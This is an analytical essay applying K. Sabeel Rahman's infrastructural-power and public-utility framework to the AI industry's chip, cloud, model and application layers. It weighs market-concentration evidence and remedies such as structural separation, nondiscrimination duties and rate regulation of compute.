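# Applying K. Sabeel Rahman's infrastructural-power framework to AI companies and compute

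## Rahman's account of private power over infrastructure

Infrastructural power is the power a firm has over people and businesses because they depend on infrastructure it controls. The American legal scholar K. Sabeel Rahman developed the idea for banks, internet providers and online platforms. He argues that law should restrain this power with tools adapted from public utility regulation, which imposes duties on private providers of essential services, such as serving all customers on fair terms. Other writers have since applied the idea to the AI industry, where developers rent processing power, or compute, from cloud companies, and many businesses build their products on foundation models, which are large AI models trained on broad data.

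Rahman is a law professor at Cornell. In 2022–23, according to Boston Review, he was associate administrator of the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the White House office that reviews federal regulations. He set out the framework in three law-review articles from 2018: *The New Utilities*, *Infrastructural Regulation and the New Utilities* and *Regulating Informational Infrastructure*. A 2020 essay, written with the Fordham law professor Zephyr Teachout, adds a proposal about advertising. Some of his plainest definitions are in his magazine writing.

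### The argument

Rahman starts by observing that people depend on some goods for much of their other economic and social activity. His examples are water, finance and internet access. A shop that loses its bank account can no longer easily pay suppliers or take money from customers.

Rahman argues that whoever sets the terms of access to such a good can exclude, overcharge or play favorites, and that the people who depend on it are in a poor position to refuse. In *Artificial Sovereigns*, a blog post from the weeks after the Cambridge Analytica revelations about the mining of Facebook profiles, he calls this domination, a term from republican political thought for arbitrary and unchecked power. Domination does not require that anyone behave badly. In *The New Octopus*, which Logic Magazine published in spring 2018, Rahman locates the threat in what a company could do rather than what it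 has done. So long as its good conduct depends on its leaders' personal decisions, and no institution can hold them to it, its power remains a threat to liberty. On his website, Rahman applies this argument to Amazon, Google, Facebook and Twitter, and treats the indisputable popularity and usefulness of their services as irrelevant to it.

In *Challenging the Curse of Bigness*, a 2016 essay for The American Prospect, Rahman complains that antitrust law had narrowed, roughly, to judging an industry by its prices and quality. By that standard, there is nothing wrong with a cheap, reliable monopoly. Under Rahman's own test, a record of good behavior is no defense. But the test also covers a very wide range of companies, because almost every supplier has some power over somebody. His framework therefore uses the definition of an infrastructural good to identify the cases that deserve special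 law.

The next premise is that competition does not reliably check this power. For internet service, Rahman relies on a finding by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecoms regulator, that most customers and content providers had no alternative. For platforms, he relies on a prediction. Users gather on one service because it is cheap and convenient, the service uses its user base and data to move into neighboring markets, and once rivals have weakened it can raise its prices. This prediction depends on what firms will do later and on whether new rivals can still enter the market. The concept of infrastructure does not settle whether competition checks a firm's power, so an application to a new industry has to establish the premise from the facts of that industry.

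Rahman concludes that if all this holds, public law should restrain private power, much as constitutions restrain governments. The aim is to make that power contestable, so that the people subject to it have some way to challenge how the firm uses it. He does not think every large firm must disappear, but he accepts that curbing domination will sometimes mean giving up some kinds of innovation.

### The Progressive Era model

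Rahman takes the argument from American reformers of the Progressive Era, in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Railroads are the standard case. Farmers had to ship their produce by rail and paid extortionate prices, while the railroad companies were not accountable to the people who used them. States responded by requiring railroads to charge fair prices and serve all customers equally. Rahman traces these duties to the common law, which had long held that carriers and innkeepers served the public and so could not turn away customers at will.

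Louis Brandeis, the lawyer and later Supreme Court justice who wrote of the "curse of bigness", wanted to break up concentrated firms. Theodore Roosevelt and the writer Herbert Croly wanted to keep them under expert supervision. In Rahman's account, the two sides disagreed about method but both feared unaccountable power, and even Brandeis would tolerate a closely regulated monopoly where consolidation served the public. *Monopoly Men*, Rahman's 2017 essay for Boston Review, compares Amazon and Google to the Vanderbilt railroads and Standard Oil because all were private companies that controlled things the rest of the economy needed.

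### Which goods are infrastructural

In *Infrastructural Regulation and the New Utilities*, Rahman defines infrastructural goods by three conditions: scale, necessity and vulnerability. His other writings explain these conditions in more detail. Scale refers to economies of scale in production, which make it hard for many small competitors to provide the good effectively. Necessity means that people, businesses and communities need the good to take part in economic and social life. Vulnerability means that the provider can exploit or exclude those who depend on it.

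Vulnerability is a separate condition from need. Everyone needs food, but a customer with ten grocers nearby is not vulnerable to any one of them. Vulnerability depends on the relation between provider and user, particularly on whether the user has other options.

Scale is less settled as a condition. The 2018 essay includes it in the definition of the category, but two years earlier, in The American Prospect, Rahman had stressed that the Progressives did not confine utility regulation to industries with increasing returns to scale. They also extended it to social necessities that private firms might come to control, and counted milk and fuel as utilities. Requiring all three conditions limits the category to a few industries, while the looser historical reading, under which necessity and the danger of domination can be enough, covers considerably more.

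### Transmission, gatekeeping and scoring power

*Regulating Informational Infrastructure* divides the power of internet platforms into three forms, and Rahman's Logic essay defines each of them with examples.

Transmission power is a firm's ability to control the flow of data or goods. Rahman's main example is Amazon, whose shipping and logistics network he compares to the railroads. Outside sellers depend on Amazon to carry their products and to show them fairly in customers' searches. Amazon can also use its data on those sales to spot a successful product, then bring out its own version at a price meant to drive the original seller out. Internet providers also have this power, because they can block or slow the data that passes through their lines.

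A firm has gatekeeping power when it controls access to something it does not own. Google does not own the internet, but most users reach it through Google Search or YouTube's suggested videos. Facebook's News Feed works in a similar way. Publishers and readers both depend on the gatekeeper. A change in the ranking algorithm can ruin a publisher, and readers see what the algorithm selects, which Rahman says is whatever holds their attention rather than what is accurate.

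Scoring power belongs to those who produce the ratings, indices and rankings that others use to make decisions. Employers use scores to screen out applicants who may quit, and judges use risk scores when setting bail. Rahman's older example is the credit rating agencies, whose AAA ratings of toxic mortgage securities helped cause the 2008 financial crisis. Scores can look neutral while reproducing the racial, gender and economic bias in the data behind them.

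The categories partly overlap. Rahman classifies Amazon's ranking of search results as transmission, but it also closely resembles gatekeeping. Scoring requires a different remedy from the other categories. A rejected job applicant is usually not the scoring company's customer, since the employer buys the score. A duty to serve all customers equally would therefore not help the applicant, who needs an audit of the system or a right to challenge the result.

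According to Rahman, all three forms of power have more effect as more goods and services depend on the same platform, and all three are hard to see. The web looks decentralized because it has millions of independent sites and sellers, but a few firms can still govern much of what happens on it.

### Firewalls, public obligations and public options

*The New Utilities* proposes three kinds of remedy. A firewall keeps a firm that controls infrastructure out of businesses that compete with its own customers. If Amazon wants to run a marketplace, Rahman writes, it cannot also produce goods for sale there. The model is the Glass-Steagall Act of 1933, which separated commercial banking from investment banking. In that case the worry was that risk would spread from one business to the other, whereas with Amazon it is a conflict of interest, so the same device serves two rather different purposes.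 (Later writers mostly call it structural separation.)

Public obligations are duties attached to the service itself, such as equal access, fair prices and nondiscrimination. Rahman's main modern example is net neutrality, the principle that internet providers must carry all traffic on equal terms. In 2015 the FCC classified broadband companies as common carriers and barred them from blocking or slowing content, but those rules are no longer in force. For platforms, Rahman suggests audits of Google's search and Uber's ride-sharing algorithms, and interoperability rules that would let other services connect to the platforms.

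The economic objection to such duties is that a company will invest less in its network if it cannot charge more for better treatment. A review of a draft of *The New Utilities* in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, notes that earlier calls for "search neutrality" had not adequately met arguments of this kind, and presents Rahman's theory as a way to do so. Rahman, like the FCC, replies that innovation also comes from those who use the network. Netflix, for example, could grow because it did not need a carrier's permission to reach viewers. This is a good answer where users are the main source of new ideas, but where the network itself is still expensive to build and improving quickly, there is a trade-off between innovation by users and investment in the network, and the principle of equal access does not determine how to balance them.

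A public option is a publicly provided service that competes with private ones. It gives people an alternative and sets a standard of price and quality that private firms have to match, which New Deal reformers called "yardstick competition". Franklin Roosevelt's push for public electric utilities such as the Tennessee Valley Authority rested on this idea. Rahman's recent example is Chattanooga, Tennessee, whose municipal electric company sells broadband. The case also shows that public options can be vulnerable to state laws and court rulings. Tennessee passed a law against municipal broadband, the FCC overrode laws of that kind, and in 2016 a federal appeals court restored them.

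Rahman trusts some of these tools, structural limits such as firewalls and public options, more than oversight of conduct. He calls oversight "managerial" because it is only as good as the people who do it, and he expects industry to stay several steps ahead of them. Structural limits depend less on the regulator because they change what a firm is able or inclined to do. This anticipates Adam Thierer's complaint, in a reply to Rahman, that regulated industries have frequently captured their regulators. It only partly answers the complaint, because someone still has to design and enforce the firewalls.

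Rahman also argues that the regulator must be more democratically accountable. His work on the water crisis in Flint, Michigan, shows why he does not think state control is enough. Cost-cutting by public officials led to lead contamination there while the city was under a state-appointed emergency manager. Rahman argues that people who depend on a water provider are vulnerable to its will, whether it is a government or a company. He wants the public to have a voice in oversight, through direct participation or through agencies that answer to it. This part of the framework is mostly a general principle, with less detail about how it would work than he gives for the firewall.

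### Regulating the business model

In their 2020 essay, Rahman and Teachout went beyond access and proposed that no essential infrastructure should rely on surveillance or be funded by targeted advertising. Google and Facebook earn most of their money from ads targeted at individual users, so they have an incentive to track people closely, keep them on the site as long as possible and promote inflammatory material that others will share. On this view, breaking up the companies would not help much, because each smaller company would have the same incentives.

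They ask the reader to imagine a public library funded this way, which would record every page a visitor turned and put the most polemical books by the door. Under their ban, a platform would charge fees instead. Facebook then had about 2.2 billion users and a little over $55 billion in annual revenue, or roughly $25 a user, which they take as a sign that the fees would be modest. They class the ban with traditional price regulation because both limit how a utility may earn money.

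The $25 figure is a worldwide average, and advertisers pay far more to reach some users than others. A fee is also hard to reconcile with equal access, since even a small one will keep some people out. Rahman's own theory raises a deeper problem, because a Google funded by subscriptions would still decide which sites people find. The ban would remove one strong motive for abusing gatekeeping power without reducing the power itself, which is presumably why it is proposed alongside breakups and common-carrier rules. The proposal also leaves open which parts of a technology conglomerate should count as a utility.

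### What Rahman has said about AI

Rahman's remarks on AI are few and mostly in passing. *The New Octopus* lists AI with technology platforms and big data among "the modern infrastructures for today's economy", and adds that such technologies are by nature diffuse even when the firms behind them are dominant. He later warns in that essay that AI allows flawed scoring systems to be used much more widely. *Artificial Sovereigns* mentions changes to how "code, AI, and algorithms operate" as one way of reshaping markets. The essay with Teachout comes closest to discussing the supply of computing power. It notes that Amazon had become the dominant cloud provider to American governments, but does not develop the point.

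In these passages AI mostly means software that ranks, scores or predicts. Rahman wrote nearly all of them in 2018, before companies sold general-purpose models for others to build on, and he does not appear to have applied the framework to chips, cloud computing or foundation models from 2023 to 2026. Others have done most of the work of extending it to AI. An early example, *Utilities for Democracy* (Simons and Ghosh, 2020), called the machine-learning algorithms of Facebook and Google a new kind of infrastructure, though these were systems that the companies ran inside their own platforms. Writing in The Nation, Teachout (2025) argued that a functioning democracy cannot depend on Microsoft's goodwill, which is the same argument from domination that was made about railroads. The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman, who draw on Rahman, examined the AI industry itself, layer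 by layer.

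## Which parts of the AI industry count as infrastructure

Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, divide the industry into four layers, together called the AI stack. The bottom layer is hardware, mainly the chips that do the calculations. The second is the cloud, the data centers whose processing power and storage developers rent over the internet. The third is the model layer, which consists of training data, foundation models, and the means of reaching them. Developers can download some models from public sites called model hubs. Other models stay with their owners, and developers send requests to them through an application programming interface (API). The top layer is applications, the products that people use. When someone asked ChatGPT for a joke in 2023, the application called on OpenAI's GPT-4 model, which ran in Microsoft's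 Azure cloud on chips that Nvidia designed and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made.

Narechania and Sitaraman's article has only a slight link to Rahman. A footnote cites *The New Utilities* as applying the law of networks, platforms and utilities (NPU law) to technology platforms, and they thank Rahman, among others, for conversations and suggestions, but the argument about AI is their own. They begin with concentrated markets and trace the harms that follow, from high prices to political influence, whereas Rahman begins with dependence. Concentration and dependence don't always occur together, because a company can have a large share of a market that nobody depends on much, and a customer can depend heavily on a supplier with a modest share.

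### Concentration from chips to applications

According to estimates that Narechania and Sitaraman collected, mostly from 2023, Nvidia had between 80 and 95 percent of the market for AI graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. TSMC had 58.5 percent of contract chipmaking in 2022, against 15.8 percent for Samsung, the only other company making comparably small and powerful chips. Only ASML, a Dutch company, made the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits and cost up to $200 million each.

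Later figures are much the same. TRENDS Research & Advisory's *The Compute Hierarchy* gives Nvidia about 88 percent of the world market in GPUs for AI, and TSMC more than 90 percent of the most advanced semiconductors. ASML still has an effective monopoly on its machines. The newer TSMC figure does not show a rise, because it covers only the most advanced chips, while the older one covers all contract manufacturing. Nvidia's GPU share overstates its hold on AI processing as a whole, because it leaves out the custom chips that Google and Amazon design for their own data centers. The World Bank puts Nvidia's share of AI chips at 70 to 95 percent and adds that competition is intensifying.

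Amazon Web Services had 32 percent of the cloud market in early 2023, Microsoft Azure had 23 percent and Google Cloud had 10 percent, and TRENDS Research & Advisory still describes the three as dominant. Narechania and Sitaraman attribute their dominance to the enormous cost of building data centers, the difficulty of switching providers, and network effects, since developers write software for the cloud that most customers use. Some businesses said that even a 20 percent discount would not persuade them to switch.

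More companies compete in models and applications than in the layers below them. In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) counted three companies at the frontier of general-purpose models (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind), with xAI as a possible fourth. A larger group behind them, including DeepSeek and Qwen, released models for anyone to download. Even more companies make applications, although some of the most popular applications belong to companies that also own models or clouds.

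### Why compute is a bottleneck

The AI Now Institute, a New York research group that studies the social effects of AI, has looked most closely at how the lower layers connect. Vipra and Myers West (2023) begin *Computational Power and AI* with the demand for compute. The compute used by AI models doubled roughly every 21 months before deep learning took hold around 2010, and in less than six months afterwards. By 2023 some companies were spending more than 80 percent of their capital on compute, and Microsoft was reportedly rationing chips among its own teams.

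Supply of Nvidia's best chip, the H100, could not keep up with demand because only TSMC could make it. A rival designer would have needed space in the same factories and an alternative to CUDA, Nvidia's proprietary software for programming its chips. Developers had spent years building tools around CUDA, so using a competing chip required more programming or rarer expertise, even when the hardware was good.

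Cloud contracts then tied model developers to cloud companies, which offered AI labs deep discounts early on, often along with investment. Microsoft put $10 billion into OpenAI and became its exclusive cloud provider. Vipra and Myers West trace this arrangement to OpenAI's need for compute. The lab got processing power it could not otherwise afford, and in return the cloud company got a large customer to justify buying more chips. Each purchase of Nvidia hardware gave developers another reason to write for CUDA, which made the hardware harder to avoid.

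The companies in this chain are also wary of each other. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were all designing chips to reduce their reliance on Nvidia. Nvidia gave early access to the H100 to CoreWeave, a small cloud company, and invested $100 million in it. CoreWeave then raised $2.3 billion in debt with its chips as collateral, and Microsoft rented capacity from it. So Nvidia, with its near-monopoly in chips, brought a new competitor into the cloud market. That is good for customers who want another cloud, but CoreWeave owed its place to Nvidia's favor, which is the kind of dependence Rahman worries about.

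The chip shortage has continued even though the H100 is no longer the newest chip. According to the think tank CNAS (2026), renting an H100 cost more in 2026 than several years earlier, although computing power normally gets cheaper as better chips arrive. Company leaders named manufacturing capacity as the main limit. CEPA's *Compute AI Bubble or Bottleneck* likewise reports tight capacity at TSMC, despite capital spending near the top of a $52–56 billion range. A shortage is weaker evidence of lasting power than a monopoly is, since new factories may end it, but while it lasts, whoever has chips to sell can choose among buyers.

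When the 2023 study came out, Vipra told Politico that regulators also found compute easier to grasp than data (*Trust busters come for AI's building blocks*). The AI Now Institute has since widened the argument. In March 2024 it joined a submission to the European Commission's consultation on competition and generative AI. Its 2025 report, *Artificial Power*, argues that the public cannot hold the industry accountable without confronting the power of firms such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta, which are reshaping the institutions and infrastructures of public life. This is closer to Rahman's argument about domination than the earlier study of supply chains was. In September 2026 two AI Now researchers finished a series on what they call Europe's "captured" AI ecosystem.

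### Whether machine learning is a natural monopoly

The argument that concentration in AI models will outlast the industry's early years comes mainly from Narechania's *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly* (2022). A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two or more. If C(Q) is the cost of producing quantity Q, the condition is that C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂) however the firms divide the output. Suppose that training a model costs F and answering each question costs c. One company can answer Q questions for F + cQ. Two companies that each train a model spend 2F + cQ to answer the same number, and if the models are equally good, the only benefit of the second F is competition.

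Narechania adds that data creates a feedback effect. The first application on the market learns from its users, improves, and attracts more users to learn from, until its lead may become insurmountable. He also suggests that bias and intrusive data collection may partly result from market power, because a company without rivals has little reason to fix them. An interview published as *Regulating AI as a Natural Monopoly* makes a slightly looser claim, that rising development costs could produce either a natural monopoly or a natural oligopoly.

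Goldstein and Salib reject both parts of this argument. In their account, F is large only for a company that wants to be first. A model's capability rises with training compute along a power law, so each further gain takes far more compute than the last, and a follower can spend much less without falling far behind. Training methods also keep improving. Vipra and Myers West cite an OpenAI estimate that matching a 2012 model took 44 times less compute in 2020. Goldstein and Salib conclude that a developer can cheaply match the best model about six months after it appears, as DeepSeek's V3 did with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The savings reach customers, and many of these models are free.

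Their second point concerns reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training reinforces its successes. Narechania and Sitaraman had listed it among the techniques likely to strengthen the feedback from user data. But the newer reasoning models learn largely in virtual environments that engineers build, where a program can check the answers. Developers therefore need good environments, which they do not get just by having more users. *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry* (2026), an article in the Albany Law Journal of Science & Technology, also calls regulators' fears about data overstated.

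DeepSeek is a serious problem for the older view. In 2023 Vipra and Myers West expected anyone competing in large models to have to build something bigger than the current best, and they doubted that smaller models trained on a larger one's output could match its substance. Sitaraman himself writes in *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence* that DeepSeek equaled or beat the American companies with a fraction of their resources. The lowest cost figures need some caution, because the cost of a training run can leave out much earlier work. DeepSeek gave $294,000 as the cost of training one model. For GPT-4, Vipra and Myers West put the final run at perhaps $50 million and the whole effort at more than $100 million.

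Even taken at face value, fast following shows only that a few companies lead and many others catch up. The frontier itself may still not be competitive. Low prices would not satisfy Rahman either. Under his framework, it matters whether dissatisfied customers can go elsewhere, and on present evidence most customers for models can.

### Open models and the layers beneath them

Many of the followers publish their models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, so that others can run and modify them. Narechania and Sitaraman anticipated the argument that such models would break up concentration, and they call it a "false promise". They point out that openness comes in degrees. Meta's license for Llama 3.1, for example, required Meta's approval for applications with more than 700 million users. A dominant company can also use openness to extend its reach, as Google did when outside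 developers wrote many applications for its open-source Android system. But their main reply is that an open model still has to run on chips, usually in the cloud, and the companies that own the chips and cloud services can favor their own models.

This is right about where the power lies. Answering millions of questions takes a lot of hardware even when the model is free, and a developer who downloads DeepSeek still depends on chips made by TSMC. Goldstein and Salib do not really contest the point, because they set chips and clouds aside as separate markets. They also say little about what happens when one company owns several layers, though they note that such integration can help competition as well as harm it, as when Google's entry into chip design gave Nvidia a competitor.

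The reply is a much weaker defense of the claim that models are infrastructure. A business that has downloaded an open model can move it to another cloud or to its own machines, and the developer cannot cut it off or raise the price. This also restrains the owners of closed models, because their customers can switch to open ones. Open models lagged integrated ones by about six months in 2026, which does not bear out Narechania and Sitaraman's prediction that they might quickly fall behind. Their comparison with Linux does not show much either, because although Linux never displaced Windows on the desktop, it became the standard system on cloud servers. Open models help least when customers need the very best model at once, and everyone relies on the developers who trail the leaders continuing to release their models.

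### Rahman's three conditions, layer by layer

Rahman's conditions of scale, necessity and vulnerability give different results for different layers of the AI stack. This is an inference from his definitions and the evidence in Narechania and Sitaraman, who do not sort the layers by these conditions themselves.

Advanced chips clearly meet the condition of scale, since a new factory costs more than $20 billion by Vipra and Myers West's estimate. Necessity is harder to show, because hardly anyone needs an H100 the way a shop needs a bank account. A fairly small number of companies buy the chips directly, and the public needs them only indirectly, through those companies. Chips qualify if indirect need counts, as it surely did for the railroads that carried a city's food. Vulnerability varies with the buyer. Google can design its own processors and bargain from a strong position, while a new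 AI company with software written for CUDA has few choices.

Cloud computing best fits Rahman's idea of infrastructure. Building it takes great scale, and businesses and governments use it for much more than AI. The United States Treasury has warned that trouble at one provider could affect many financial firms at once. Customers also become more vulnerable after they choose a provider. A new customer has at least three large ones to choose from, but once it has built its systems around one, switching means retraining, rewriting software and paying fees to take its data out. Rahman's framework can account for this change better than market shares can.

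Foundation models are a doubtful case of infrastructure. The best ones are expensive to train, but cheaper substitutes follow within months. Many businesses now rely on having some model, but not on any particular one. A company whose product works only with one developer's API is more dependent on that developer, to a degree set by how long it would take to rewrite the product. The case for counting foundation models as infrastructure would be stronger if competitors stopped releasing substitutes or took years to catch up.

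Most applications fail the test because they are easy to build and to replace. The exceptions are mainly applications that people cannot choose for themselves.

### The forms of power in AI

Transmission power, control over the flow of goods or data, describes the allocation of scarce chips quite well. Narechania and Sitaraman cite reports that Nvidia preferred not to give large allocations to companies trying to compete with it, and that TSMC put Apple's orders ahead of those for networking and PC chips during a shortage. They discuss both as discrimination by dominant suppliers. Calling them transmission power is an inference, but a modest one, since a railroad that chooses whose grain to carry does much the same thing.

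Under Rahman's definition, a gatekeeper controls access to something it does not own. A developer such as OpenAI has similar power, since it sets the price and terms of its API and could offer its own applications an earlier or better version of the model, but it does not meet the definition because it owns its models. An incident from 2023 that Narechania and Sitaraman mention is a closer match. Microsoft licensed its search data to rival search engines and threatened to cut them off if they used it to train AI models. Microsoft did not own the underlying web pages, but its rivals relied on its index to reach them. A chatbot that selects which sources its users hear about would be a gatekeeper in the same sense.

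Scoring power works differently because the people being scored do not choose the model. When an employer uses a foundation model to rank job applicants, the applicants may not know that the tool exists. Narechania and Sitaraman warn that a flaw in one model will carry over into every application built on it. An applicant could therefore be misjudged in the same way by many employers, even if their hiring tools carry different brand names. Competition among model developers does little for the applicant. The strongest evidence against treating models as infrastructure is that customers can switch, but this does not apply to the people those customers score.

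### How loose the definition is

A common objection to NPU law is that its idea of a utility is too loose to decide cases. Narechania and Sitaraman describe NPU law as covering industries that have network effects and "functional or actual monopoly or oligopoly characteristics". All the lower layers of the AI stack fit that description, but so does much of the rest of the technology industry.

In *On the Infrastructural Nature of NPUs*, Villanova law professor Frischmann makes a milder criticism of the casebook that Sitaraman and three colleagues wrote on the subject. He likes its broad definition of infrastructure as a shared means to many ends, but finds that its reasons for having such law "seem incomplete". He wants a better account of how these industries differ from horses, or from most other goods. Without one, scholars will struggle to explain why Nvidia should count as a utility.

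His own criteria for infrastructure are that many users can share the resource without using it up, that demand for it comes mainly from what people produce with it, and that they can produce a wide range of things. He does not apply them to AI in that essay, but on the sharing criterion the model layer would have the best claim to be infrastructure. Any number of people can use a copy of a model's weights, while cloud capacity can be shared only when there is some to spare, and a chip that one company has bought is not available to another. This would be awkward for Rahman's framework, because Rahman's conditions point to the layers below the model.

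McNish (2026) argues that economic theorists defined natural monopoly so strictly that it became a "unicorn", possible to describe but absent from the real world, and proposes a five-part test for deciding which products and services to regulate as one. In the AI stack, ASML may be the only company that comes close to meeting the strict definition, while a loose one includes everyone from ASML to OpenAI. Rahman's conditions are more useful than either definition because they focus on who depends on a firm and whether those users can leave. However, they do not set a threshold for how hard leaving has to be. For example, waiting six months for an open model of the same quality might make no difference to a hospital's scheduling office but put a company that sells programming tools out of business.

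## Separating AI businesses and giving them duties to serve

A cloud company that has invested billions of dollars in an AI lab may also rent chips to that lab's competitors. When chips run short, the company must choose whom to supply, and it gains if its own lab outperforms the others. Staff at the FTC, the US competition and consumer protection agency, studied three such partnerships: Microsoft's with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. The three cloud companies had invested more than $20 billion in total and were also developing their own models. The FTC staff found that the deals gave the cloud companies equity and some share of revenue, along with consultation, control and exclusivity rights that varied by partnership.

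*How to Regulate the Cloud* (Ramzanali, 2025) takes a more specific example from the same study. One large cloud company gave a startup lower priority for scarce chips in order to serve a major AI partner. Narechania and Sitaraman would address such conduct by separating the businesses, requiring equal treatment, regulating prices or making it easier for customers to switch.

### Separating clouds from models

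A separation rule would stop a cloud company from owning an AI lab. Narechania and Sitaraman model the rule on the Hepburn Act of 1906, which barred railroads, with one exception, from carrying goods for companies in which they had a stake. Without that ban, a railroad that owned a coal mine could have given its own coal the first empty wagons. Narechania and Sitaraman would separate the cloud from the layers above it, but leave chips and clouds together for now because integrating the two may have real benefits. The rule's great attraction is that it is easy to check. A regulator only has to find out what the company owns, not why a startup waited six months for its chips.

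Ramzanali has drafted a bill that would separate the business of renting out computing power and the platforms for building software on it from the business of AI models, applications and finished software. The separated companies could not share staff or directors. He would exempt companies that run data centers only for themselves, such as Meta, because many ordinary businesses also own their computers. But this exemption gives a cloud company that puts its models first a reason to stop renting to outsiders, which would worsen the shortage for everyone else.

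A ban on ownership would also fail to cover much of what the FTC staff described, since Microsoft and Amazon hold stakes in labs without owning them outright. Extending the ban to investments and revenue shares would solve that problem but cut off an important source of money, as Amazon alone put $8 billion into Anthropic. A strict rule could leave fewer labs able to compete at the frontier, at least until other investors replaced the cloud companies.

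The Open Markets Institute's *Engineering the Cloud Commons* goes further and would make the dominant technology companies sell their cloud businesses completely, so that Microsoft, for example, could no longer use its operating system to steer customers to its cloud. A dedicated regulator would then audit and stress-test the independent clouds. Teachout describes the plan as starting with equal access and price regulation, followed by divestiture. For Europe, von Thun and Colville's *Taming the Hyperscalers* would also accept functional separation, in which the parent keeps the cloud business but has to run it independently. The AI Now Institute's 2023 and 2025 reports call for separation too, and Ramzanali cites them in support of nondiscrimination rules.

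Ramzanali argues that shareholders might even profit from a breakup, because investors tend to undervalue conglomerates and some customers dislike buying from a competitor. But if the gain were that clear, the companies would probably have split up already.

### Equal treatment and easier switching

Under a nondiscrimination rule, the cloud company could keep its lab but would have to offer the lab's competitors the same terms. Narechania and Sitaraman would apply such rules to clouds, commercial stores of training data, models and their APIs, and, while chips are scarce, to chip designers and manufacturers. Without some rule about price, a company could meet a duty to serve everyone by quoting its competitors a price they could never pay. Utilities traditionally had to publish their prices, called tariffs, and charge every customer accordingly.

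Narechania and Sitaraman regard an equal-treatment rule as a second-best answer to self-preferencing. Regulators have to find violations inside the company's daily business, and customers may be afraid to report a supplier they depend on. The rule is still useful after a breakup, because an independent cloud provider could favor its largest customer as easily as an integrated one could favor its own subsidiary.

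Equal treatment is hard to define in a shortage. Ramzanali's bill would forbid discrimination among "similarly situated" customers, and would specifically ban reserving limited supply for preferred ones. But a lab that has promised to buy chips for five years is not obviously in the same situation as a startup that wants them for a month, and the cloud company may have built the data center because of the lab's promise. Most of today's contracts survive if the regulator accepts this distinction, but if it doesn't, customers have less reason to make the commitments that pay for new data centers.

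Interoperability rules target a different abuse, making it hard for customers to leave. Narechania and Sitaraman compare them to the rules that let people keep their phone numbers when they change carriers. A common API across clouds or models would let a developer switch without rewriting its product. Ramzanali separates this continuous connection from data portability, the one-time transfer of everything a customer has stored. He would make cloud companies offer portability at no charge. His example is a life-science company that stores its data with Amazon, analyzes it with Microsoft's tools and trains models on CoreWeave's cheaper chips. Moving large amounts of data between clouds will still take time and money, and switching does not help much if every cloud is short of chips.

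Narechania and Sitaraman also suggest mandatory federated learning, in which several companies train a shared model while each keeps its data on its own machines. This would spread the benefit of user data among competitors. It is the least convincing of their proposals, because Goldstein and Salib's evidence suggests user data now matters less than it did, and because the companies would have to cooperate closely on the product they are competing to sell.

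### What a regulated price would look like

Rate regulation addresses overcharging. The usual method allows a company to recover its costs and earn a reasonable return on what it has invested:

Required revenue = operating costs + depreciation + allowed return × capital

In an illustrative example, a cluster of 200,000 chips costs $10 billion to build and $1.5 billion a year to run, and the regulator allows a return of 9 percent. Customers rent the chips 70 percent of the time, which comes to about 1.23 billion chip-hours a year.

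| First year | Chips last five years | Chips last three years |
|---|---|---|
| Operating costs | $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Depreciation | $2.0 billion | $3.3 billion |
| Return on capital | $0.9 billion | $0.9 billion |
| Required revenue | $4.4 billion | $5.7 billion |
| Price per chip-hour | $3.59 | $4.67 |

The higher price is 30 percent above the lower one entirely because of different estimates of how long the chips will stay useful. A two-year error changes yearly depreciation by about 5 percent for a power plant expected to last forty years, but by two-thirds for these chips. The company would argue for a useful life of three years, citing Nvidia's next chip, while its customers would argue for five, citing the rise in H100 rents.

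If the regulator assumes the chips will last five years and they are worthless after three, $4 billion of their cost has not been recovered. Either customers keep paying for useless chips, or investors take the loss and demand a higher return next time. If the regulator assumes three years and the chips last five, early customers pay for the entire cluster and later ones pay only the operating costs, about $1.22 an hour. The price also depends on how much the cluster is used. If the chips are rented 50 percent of the time instead of 70, the five-year price rises to $5.02 because customers also pay for the idle machines.

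A guaranteed return can also reward a company for building too much. If the company can raise money at 7 percent and the regulator allows it 9, every additional $1 billion of approved investment earns its owners about $20 million in the first year, even if no one needs the chips. Software that gets more work out of existing chips doesn't earn this return. Economists call this the Averch-Johnson effect. Markovits, in *"Public Utility" Regulation*, warns that it can distort so many kinds of decision that a regulator would have to control nearly all of them to prevent it. He does not assume that the result is always wasteful, because the rest of the economy has distortions too. Extra clusters would help during a shortage, but the company would still earn the return after the shortage ended.

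A regulated price also does not determine who gets the chips. If more customers want chips at $3.59 than the cluster can serve, the company still has to choose which ones to serve, so price regulation would need to be paired with an equal-treatment rule.

### Advance rules and antitrust suits

Antitrust law already applies to cloud companies, so the case for new rules depends partly on whether that law works well enough. Narechania and Sitaraman think American courts have made the relevant cases too hard to win. For example, a cloud company might charge rival labs high prices while its own lab undercuts them. In a 2009 case about AT&T's internet service, the Supreme Court held that a company with no duty to sell to its competitors at wholesale had no duty to offer them terms on which they could compete. The Court has also been skeptical of claims that a company sold below cost to drive out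 rivals, or that competitors must have access to an essential facility. Private suits are unlikely to fill the gap when the injured company depends on the one it would have to sue.

Antitrust is also slow. The Justice Department sued Google over its search business in October 2020. A judge found that Google had broken the law in August 2024 and ordered remedies in September 2025, almost five years after the case began and before any appeal. The European Commission ruled against Google's treatment of rival shopping services in 2017, and the EU's highest court upheld that decision in 2024. de Streel (2026) notes in *EU Big Tech Laws* that such cases often last more than a decade. Even five years would use up the longer chip lifetime in the example above, so the hardware the startup was waiting for might be obsolete by the time a court helped it.

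The search case also partly supports the argument against regulating in advance. OpenAI released ChatGPT two years after the government sued, and by 2025 chatbots gave many people another way to find information. Regulators writing a rule for search engines in 2020 would probably not have anticipated them. Narechania and Sitaraman concede that an advance rule can miss its target or keep new companies out. But they expect regulating too late to do more damage, because an industry left alone while it is young may become too powerful to regulate. Their argument is more persuasive for clouds, where the same three companies have led for years, than for models, where competitors keep catching up with the leaders.

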